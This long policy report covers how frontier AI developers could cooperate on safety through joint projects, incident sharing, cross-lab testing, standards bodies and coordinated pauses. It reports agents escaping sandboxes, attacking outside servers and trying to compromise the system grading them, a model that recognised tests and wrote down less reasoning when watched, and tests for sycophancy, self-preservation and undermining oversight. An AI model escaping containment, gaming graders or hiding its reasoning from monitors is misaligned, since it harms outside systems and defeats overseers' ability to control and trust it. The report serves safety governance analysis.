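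Finally, members need to know what they can take with them if they leave. If the developer with 35 units left, the others would have 65, but the departing developer would take knowledge that all three had developed. Letting members leave easily could therefore create a stronger competitor, but making it hard to leave could trap a member in a project it considers unsafe. In Forethought's design, all the founders can use switches to shut down the data centres, mainly to stop the United States from taking over. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

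The draft treaty is an interim agreement that members would have to replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Five years after AGI could be much too late to bargain with whoever controls it.

### How a joint project could fail

A merger could lead rivals to form their own bloc. The Soviet Union launched its own satellite network, Intersputnik, in 1971. It remained small, but China is a much stronger competitor in AI. Bostrom admits that the chance to buy shares wouldn't persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects today, though it might make them hurry a little less. An early sign of a rival bloc would be a government ordering its developers to share chips or staff.

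A single project would also be one target for theft, and a large enough one could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. One commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thinks it would be hard, and perhaps impossible, to stop the technology from spreading beyond a multinational project. Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the nine founders, so that unlocking them would require the consent of six. That would protect stored weights, but the project would have to unlock them to run the model, and an insider could copy them then. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which had 130,000 workers, as proof that large projects can keep secrets. The Manhattan Project did keep its work secret from the public, but Soviet spies worked inside it.

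The same secrecy could help a few people capture the project. Bostrom notes that Harry Truman, who was Roosevelt's vice-president, didn't know about the Manhattan Project until after Roosevelt's death. Forethought's draft treaty would forbid the project to build an AI loyal to any one country or person, but this rule is useful only if people outside the leadership can test the AI for such loyalty. Members should worry if those people lose access to the AI, or if the managers who want a model released start choosing who judges its safety.

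Protecting against capture usually means requiring more people to agree, which slows decisions. Bostrom expects that if AI advances very quickly, regulation won't keep up, and much will depend on the judgement of the few people in charge. Intelsat's 60-day rule is a useful compromise, but at fivefold growth a year, the computing power used in frontier training would rise by about 30% in 60 days. The founding agreement should therefore say whether training continues or pauses while members argue, since that determines whether delays favour speed or care.

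## Sharing safety tests, incidents and standards

Developers that won't give up control of their models can still cooperate on safety while they compete. They have used this approach more than any other, and its steps differ in how much a company must reveal. A company can choose what to show when it publishes its safety methods, but reporting an incident means admitting a failure. If it lets a rival test its models, the rival may find weaknesses the company didn't know about. Common thresholds for release could require it to disclose results for unreleased models. Sharing safety tools can reveal the most, because outsiders may get to use an unreleased model themselves.

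### Publishing methods and exchanging them in private

Developers can use their rivals' published safety research without asking, but some useful material is too dangerous to publish. A collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) helps developers test their defences but also helps attackers get past them.

The Frontier Model Forum, which dates from July 2023, exists partly so that developers can exchange such material privately. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three kinds of information:

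- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks or ways of tampering with training data
- threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. Members may also use the information to create training data, but only to fix known safety gaps.

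Outsiders can't tell how well this works. Felstead noted in 2025 that very few details were public about how members of the Frontier Model Forum share information, and the Forum has added little since. According to its *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used shared material to prepare guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. It hasn't said publicly how much each member contributes, how quickly, or what happens to a member that holds something back.

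Some results are neither fully published nor kept secret. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) outlines three tiers of disclosure for tests of AI's biological dangers, with only some of the information going to the public.

### Reporting incidents

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes "information sharing" from "incident reporting", though people often use the terms interchangeably. Sharing is continuous, mutual and usually voluntary. Reporting means formally notifying a government after an event that meets a set definition, and the law usually requires it. Incident response, which means containing and repairing the damage, is a third task, and a government that receives reports may not have the staff to help with it.

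The distinction matters most for near misses, in which something goes wrong without causing harm. Few meet the definition of a reportable incident, but other developers could learn from them. The Forum warns that companies would tell their rivals less if telling them about a near miss created a legal duty to report it to the government. This is probably true, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have their own reasons to want narrow rules.

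The Australian government is no longer willing to rely on voluntary disclosure by AI companies. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into one of its health websites, and the government called the company's disclosure inadequate. On 10 November it announced that it would require frontier developers to notify it of incidents rapidly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement doesn't define an incident or say which companies the duty would cover. An official review recommended exploring protections to encourage companies to report near misses, but the announcement doesn't limit how the government could use the information companies report.

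The United States has similar proposals. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed that developers report dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Amodei wants the law to require companies to report serious incidents publicly, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Public reports are harder to suppress, but companies will disclose less in them.

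### A worked example with an escaped agent

Suppose a developer is testing how well an agent can attack computer systems. Because of a wrong setting in the software that isolates the test, the agent reaches the internet, breaks into a medical supplier's server and copies some passwords. Staff notice nine hours later and stop it. Five other developers use the same isolation software.

The supplier has to know at once so it can change its passwords, and the other developers have to know soon. If each of them has a 1% chance per day of suffering the same escape until someone warns it, the chance that at least one of them will is about 5% after one day, 14% after three days and 78% after 30 days. The developer therefore shouldn't wait for a full investigation before warning them.

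However, the Forum argues that deadlines too short for proper analysis make reports unreliable. The developer can deal with this by reporting in stages, as in the table. The deadlines are suggestions, not legal requirements.

| Detail | Who needs it | How soon | Would it help a competitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which server the agent entered and what it copied | The supplier and the government | At once | No |
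| Which setting failed and how to check for it | Other developers and the makers of the isolation software | Within a day | Hardly, though attackers could use it until everyone has fixed the setting |
| What the agent did, step by step | The government and other developers | Within three days | Somewhat, because it shows how capable the agent is |
| Why nobody noticed for nine hours | The government and other developers | Within 30 days | Hardly |
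| The test's prompts and scoring method | An outside investigator | Within 30 days | Yes, because they could also be useful in training |
| The model's size, training methods and release date | Usually nobody outside the company | Never | Yes, a great deal |

The developer will probably be most reluctant to explain the nine-hour delay, but the explanation would give competitors almost no advantage. Other developers need it because their own monitoring may be just as slow. Companies can reasonably leave trade secrets out of a report, so whoever receives it should ask whether each omission protects a secret or just the company's reputation.

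If a firewall had stopped the agent before it reached the supplier, the developer might have had no legal duty to tell anyone, but the other five developers would still have needed to know about the setting within a day.

### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in early summer 2025, when they ran safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the models' usual external safeguards, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, so the results apply to the models and not quite to the products customers use.

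Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report that Anthropic tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation, and willingness to help with misuse. It also tested whether a model could undermine safety tests and human oversight. All the tests used simulated situations.

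Anthropic found that, overall, o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks well, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Both companies published their results on 27 August, so neither could wait to see the other's published results first.

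A rival has no reason to overlook a model's faults, and the rival's tests may cover problems that the model's own developer never thought of. Anthropic's results were also more believable because they were partly favourable to a competitor. But the models were already in use, so bad results could have led to a fix or bad publicity, not a delayed release.

The companies could get more from the next exercise by testing each other's models a few weeks before release. *Racing to the Precipice* describes how knowing a rival's capability can make a trailing team less careful, so the testers should report only the safety problems they find. They could also work in a separate team that has no contact with their own company's product staff, or an outside assessor could run the tests.

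### Common thresholds and the standards talks

Test results mean little unless developers agree on which results are bad. A shared threshold would specify a test, the result that counts as too dangerous, and the safeguards a developer must have before releasing a model that reaches it.

Companies follow some technical standards without much supervision. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of USB connectors, where a company that ignores the standard makes a product that doesn't fit anything. Electronics makers switched to lead-free solder because they couldn't otherwise sell in the European Union. Neither reason applies as easily to AI safety. A model that hasn't been safety-tested works just as well for most customers, at least until something goes wrong, so a safety standard needs someone who can withhold approval.

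On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a body to do this, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry pays for FINRA but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Within days, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Amodei and Altman broadly agreed on the idea. All three wanted outside testing of frontier models before release and a body that could set standards, certify companies and limit access to models that were too dangerous.

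OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The talks had started before that month's public alarm about AI. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces them to Hassabis's essay, citing CNN.

By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had dropped government supervision from their plan for a shared standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and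 for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but hadn't said how it would enforce its standards.

By early December, there was no clear sign that the authority had launched. On 30 November OpenAI was still proposing "a starting point" for shared safety standards, which suggests the companies hadn't settled on any. The planned launch date hasn't passed, so the talks may still succeed. But the companies have dropped the part of Hassabis's proposal that would have been hardest for them to ignore. Without the Securities and Exchange Commission, a brokerage that disliked FINRA's rules could try to weaken FINRA or leave it, and AI companies could do the same with their authority.

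Two other agreements promise more. In November ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developers Mistral and Cohere, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with six governments. They promised some independent testing, early warnings of danger and common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments haven't signed. It is also unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

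Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six American technology companies that signed a White House accord in September have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These are the nearest deadlines that anyone can check. But if each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards, the results may be hard to compare, and a standards authority would still be needed.

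### Sharing safety tools

A developer can also let others use a tool it has built. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The aim was to fix those flaws before attackers had similar models. The project began with about 50 partners, who could use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the whole industry. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, which first had to meet its requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

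Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* gives figures for some of them. The internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in version 148.

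Finding flaws soon became easier than fixing them. Anthropic says that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and repair what the model finds. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that almost none of the flaws had been fixed at the time and that Anthropic was asking people to trust its data without seeing the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

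Anthropic later published a ledger of findings, but it hasn't settled the argument. After five months, the security company VulnCheck found that parts of the ledger didn't match. One list had 70 entries with standard public identifiers for software flaws, while the main ledger had 82. VulnCheck also couldn't reconcile the entries with Anthropic's claim of 421 fixes, though it still considers AI tools very useful for finding flaws. Mozilla's repairs are the best evidence for the project because outsiders can inspect the product that contains them. The total of 10,000 flaws is weaker evidence until more of them are public.

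Sharing access through Glasswing is generous in one sense, but Anthropic decides who can take part and could withdraw that access. Cooperation would be more durable if developers controlled a tool jointly. The Forum plans to develop tools that are too sensitive to publish, and to distribute them more widely. Pooling computing power, which is on Felstead's list, would make safety tests more affordable for small laboratories.

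### Where sharing breaks down

Safety knowledge can make models more capable. A training method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Even a warning about a model's dangerous capability can help rivals, because they learn that the capability is possible. The Forum's rules about permitted use can't fully prevent this because people remember what they have read. Developers should share test results and defences first, and share training methods only if the gain in safety is clearly greater than the gain in capability.

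Standards can also end up too low. Suppose three developers test new models for two, four and six weeks. If all three must agree on a minimum, they may settle on two weeks, which requires nothing new of anyone. The most careful developer might cut its tests to two weeks, because it would get the same certificate either way. A majority vote could raise the minimum to four weeks, but the developer that tests for two weeks might then leave. It would be more likely to stay if customers or governments required certified models.

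A large developer that helps write a standard can put its competitors at a disadvantage. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that such a company gains influence over when, or whether, a rival's model may be released. It makes a similar complaint about Glasswing, whose members had exclusive use of a model that Anthropic described as far ahead of anything public. Even if competition law allows these arrangements, they could leave a small company outside the group with worse defences and less warning of threats.

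Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would have particular trouble meeting standards written by companies that keep their models on their own computers. Even responsible open-weight developers can't monitor every user or recall a bad model. A fair standard would set an acceptable level of risk and let developers show in different ways that they meet it. Some open models would still fail, because certain safeguards are impossible after release.

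The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, but its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June 2026 that it still had the same six members. None of them is a Chinese company. *Frontier Model Forum*, an online article, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum in April to exchange ways of detecting Chinese rivals that were copying their models by collecting the models' answers. Stopping such copying may be good for security, but it also protects the three companies' revenue, and Chinese developers are unlikely to see the Forum as a neutral place to send a safety warning.

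The most predictable failure is that a company doesn't report something embarrassing. The American nuclear industry had a strong reason to overcome this problem in 1979, because one company's accident had hurt every company in the industry. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, public support for nuclear power was at 46%, down from 69% two years earlier, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. That December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and shares the results among its members.

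Keeping evaluations within the industry makes it easier for companies to be honest, but the public can't check those evaluations. As a compromise, AI developers could keep near misses confidential among themselves for a limited time, but immediately report incidents that harm outsiders to the government and the victims. A company that conceals a reportable incident should face a much larger penalty than one that reports it late.

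### Whether sharing has changed a release

There is little public evidence that sharing has made a frontier developer delay, change or cancel a model. The Forum says that shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its member companies, but it doesn't name a model or a decision. It may be withholding these details because describing a fix could reveal the flaw, but without them outsiders can't verify the benefits.

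The 2025 exercise provides a possible case. OpenAI launched GPT-5 between the tests and the publication of the results. OpenAI (2025) described the model as substantially better on sycophancy, one of the problems Anthropic had tested for. The tests may have prompted this improvement, but OpenAI could easily have been working on sycophancy anyway. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone training its next flagship model is no better evidence, because Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first.

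The release Glasswing changed was Firefox, not an AI model. Developers could provide better evidence that sharing affects model releases by stating, at each launch, which warnings or test results they received from rivals and what they changed as a result. They could do this without describing the flaws, and an outside auditor could check the statement against the company's records.

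## Agreeing to slow down or pause

Developers that share test results may all learn that a model is dangerous, but nothing obliges any of them to stop building it. If safety work needs more time, someone has to delay development.

A company can pause without needing anyone's agreement, but it then bears all the losses while its rivals carry on. In a coordinated pause, every participant stops, so they share the losses. Under a pacing agreement, they all continue more slowly. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a version in which the slowdown lasts until safety research catches up.

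Suppose a developer normally raises capability by 10 units a month. A two-month pause would put it 20 units behind, and so would slowing to 8 units a month for ten months. The pause is easier to check, because any large training run would violate it. The parties need a measure of capability that they all trust to tell growth of 8 units from growth of 10.

### From a failed test to a restart

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for coordinated pausing. Suppose company A is training a model that turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks. The scheme would work as follows.

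1. **Test.** Company A tests the model for dangerous capabilities, or lets an outside assessor do it.
2. **Failure.** The model breaks into a practice network that should have been beyond it. A stops training the model, along with any other work that the scheme specifies.
3. **Notice.** A tells the other developers which capability it found.
4. **Halt by all.** The others stop related work, such as training models of similar capability.
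5. **Analysis.** Researchers work out how dangerous the capability is and what precautions it calls for.
6. **Restart.** Developers resume the work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The general halt makes it easier for A to be honest. If A had to stop alone for three months, with rivals only weeks behind, it would lose first place and would have a strong reason to run weak tests or keep quiet about the results. If everyone stops, A keeps its place but still loses time, which it could avoid by running weak tests.

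Deciding what counts as "related" work is also difficult, because a rival could get around a narrow definition by changing its method slightly, while under a wide one a single false alarm could stop harmless research across the industry.

Each of Alaga and Schuett's four versions of the scheme has its own weakness.

| Version | Why a developer would stop | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The public can't react to a failure it never hears about |
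| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers | Competition law, and the difficulty of suing a rival in time |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor that all the developers use | A developer could leave for a more lenient auditor |
| Legal requirement | The law | Legislators have to pass it, and it may not bind foreign developers |

Precedents for voluntary restraint are mixed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep research on new DNA technologies from getting ahead of safety. It also cites Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. AI developers have scientific traditions like those of the Asilomar participants, but their commercial position is much closer to Boeing's.

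### What happened in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, used to include a pledge to pause development, on its own if necessary, if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June it offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post, dismisses this offer as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse.

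The Hugging Face incident followed in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment while running on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. According to Holland & Knight, about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face's systems, and some tried to compromise the system grading them.

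The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, OpenAI would then have notified its rivals, and they would have halted related work. No such scheme existed, so each company decided for itself what to do.

On 28 July, employees of rival developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and the total later passed 1,300. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. The blogger Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the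 signatories asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. People who disagreed about whether to slow down could therefore all sign. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) concludes that no single developer could risk slowing down alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down a little. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

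On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace across the industry. He gave two reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face agents had shown what a misaligned group could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

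1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also said that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two would be very valuable now.

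*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators as well. Hassabis expressed support. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed too. But he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

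OpenAI soon had to stop again. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

Anthropic was the next to delay. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a full pause and proposed a law that would include limits on speed. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. UA.News'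 *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and related teams, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI could become.

The table compares what each developer said with what it had done by early December.

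| Developer | What it promised or endorsed | What it had done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators; a 14-day wait before each new frontier model helps to build the next | Started work with evaluators; delayed one pretraining run; moved staff to safety work |
| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators; shared limits on capability | Started a pilot with evaluators; paused some training in August and September; shelved one release |
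| Google | A slower pace, which Hassabis endorsed | Joined the talks on a standards authority |
| xAI | A slower pace, though Musk expected research to continue | Signed the White House accord |
| Meta | No industry-wide slowdown | Delayed one model; signed the White House accord |

Each delay in the right-hand column was one company's own decision, and no two developers had announced a common limit. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, even the promise about evaluators has weakened in practice, because the companies are giving them less than employee-like access.

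It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay as a business risk in its 26 October filing for investors. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the delay is likely real. Still, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on schedule, ten days before its shares began trading. A few weeks before the announcement, the evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

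### What to limit

Developers could limit the computing power they use for training, the use of AI in their own research, other internal uses of new models, or public release. These choices lead to very different delays.

A limit on training compute is relatively easy to express as a number. But if developers learn to get the same result from half as much compute, they can keep advancing without breaking the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from such efficiency gains.

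Developers could limit automated research to slow that acceleration, either by capping the computing power they spend on AI research or by waiting before using each new model to build better ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. Alignment and security work are exempt, so Anthropic has to decide which projects count as safety work, even though some also make models more capable.

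A limit on releases doesn't restrict research, which is probably why Musk found it realistic. It protects people from misuse of a new model and gives testers more time, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because nearly all the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. To prevent a similar attack, developers would need to limit how they use unreleased models themselves, for example by not giving any agent internet access until its safeguards pass a test.

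In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how long three of these measures would delay dangerous AI. He works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours a much longer pause.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
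| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

Delaying a pretraining run has little effect because other research continues in the meantime, so the run can start with better methods. A waiting period applies to every generation of models, and the delays add up. The figures are uncertain, and Lifland thinks the estimate in the top row is slightly too low. The estimate in the bottom row is based on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

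Amodei calls the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because six weeks can decide which company is first without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous system. Anyone judging a proposed slowdown therefore needs an estimate of how long it would delay such a system, since the size of a company's sacrifice is weak evidence of that.

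The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests moving resources instead of leaving them idle. Fist, Khan and colleagues set out its plan in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The government would define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Developers that crossed one would get incentives to shift staff and computing power from the riskiest research toward making automation safer or putting existing AI to use. This would be less costly than a halt, and customers might hardly notice it. But the plan depends on someone being able to tell risky research from the rest, and Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

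### Choosing the trigger

A trigger could be a failed test, an incident or a level on some general scale. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a scale. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Its log-perplexity on text that it hasn't seen is

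−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before passing it.

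Such a limit would stop developers before they discovered a dangerous ability by accident. They would also have to reveal less than if they described their training methods. However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI doesn't consider different laboratories' scores directly comparable. Scores depend on the text a developer tests with and on how it divides that text into tokens. An independent assessor could reduce the problem by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring the loss per character.

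Perplexity also measures only part of a model's capability. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in capability after reinforcement learning, or if one had better software for using tools. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". A sensible compromise would be to use perplexity to decide when developers must stop and run tests, and to use the test results to decide whether they may continue. Pachocki hasn't proposed a number or a date for the first limit.

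### Length and restart

A fixed-length pause is easier to plan for than an open-ended one, because investors can estimate its cost and rivals know when they can resume. But the safety problem may not be solved by the deadline, and extending the pause would require a new negotiation. An open-ended pause avoids that negotiation but needs a clear test for ending it, or the most impatient developer will decide that the problem is solved.

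Astra shows what can happen without such a test. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and do more testing. The testers found that the model could recognise a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. The pause may have improved OpenAI's security, but it didn't resolve the testers' main concern.

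Anthropic's present delay has a minimum length and a condition for extending it, which is better than a fixed date alone. But Anthropic decides whether it has met the condition. Pachocki gives a more specific example of a restart test, in which developers would have to find a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. Someone would still have to specify how well the new method must work. For instance, the parties could require it to catch 95% of a set of planted misbehaviours that an outside assessor keeps secret.

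The agreement also needs a rule for what happens if one developer restarts early. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every developer had such a clause, one breach could end the pause for all of them. A gentler rule would give the developer that restarted 14 days to stop again before the others could resume, which would allow for honest mistakes.

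### How long the leaders can afford to wait

The developers in an agreement have to worry about those outside it. Let L be the participants' lead in months, H the length of their halt, and s the outsiders' speed during the halt as a share of their normal speed. When the halt ends, the remaining lead is

L − sH

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading models by four months. If open-weight developers kept up their normal pace while the leaders paused, a three-month pause would cut the lead to one month. During a six-month pause, the open-weight developers would catch up after four months and could be two months ahead by the end.

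That calculation assumes that outsiders don't depend on the leaders' work. If they do, they will slow down too.

| Outsiders' speed during the halt | Lead after three months | Lead after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 month | None; the outsiders are 2 months ahead |
| Three quarters | 1.75 months | None; the outsiders are half a month ahead |
| Half | 2.5 months | 1 month |
| One quarter | 3.25 months | 2.5 months |

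ChinaTalk gives evidence that Chinese developers depend on American ones. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, training their models on the answers of American models. They also save money by waiting, because specialised training data often becomes much cheaper within months.

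Suppose distillation always lets outsiders make up half of the lead that computing power would give. A six-month halt would cut that lead from 13 months to 7. The actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.5, so the halt would shorten it by three months instead of six, as in the "half" row of the table. But outsiders might slow down very little at first, because they could still learn from models that were already public. A short halt might therefore shorten the lead by nearly the halt's full length, and a longer one by a smaller fraction of its length.

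American developers that moved half their computing power to safety work would lose only 3.25 months of their 13-month lead, if each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time. Their sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each accounts for a quarter of the lead. After allowing for distillation, the loss would be about 1.6 months.

If the leaders only hold back releases, their true lead might stay the same or even grow, because they keep improving their models in private while outsiders have fewer new ones to copy. To customers, the lead would appear to shrink, since the outsiders' public models would be catching up with the leaders' public models. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because the most advanced systems improve as fast as before.

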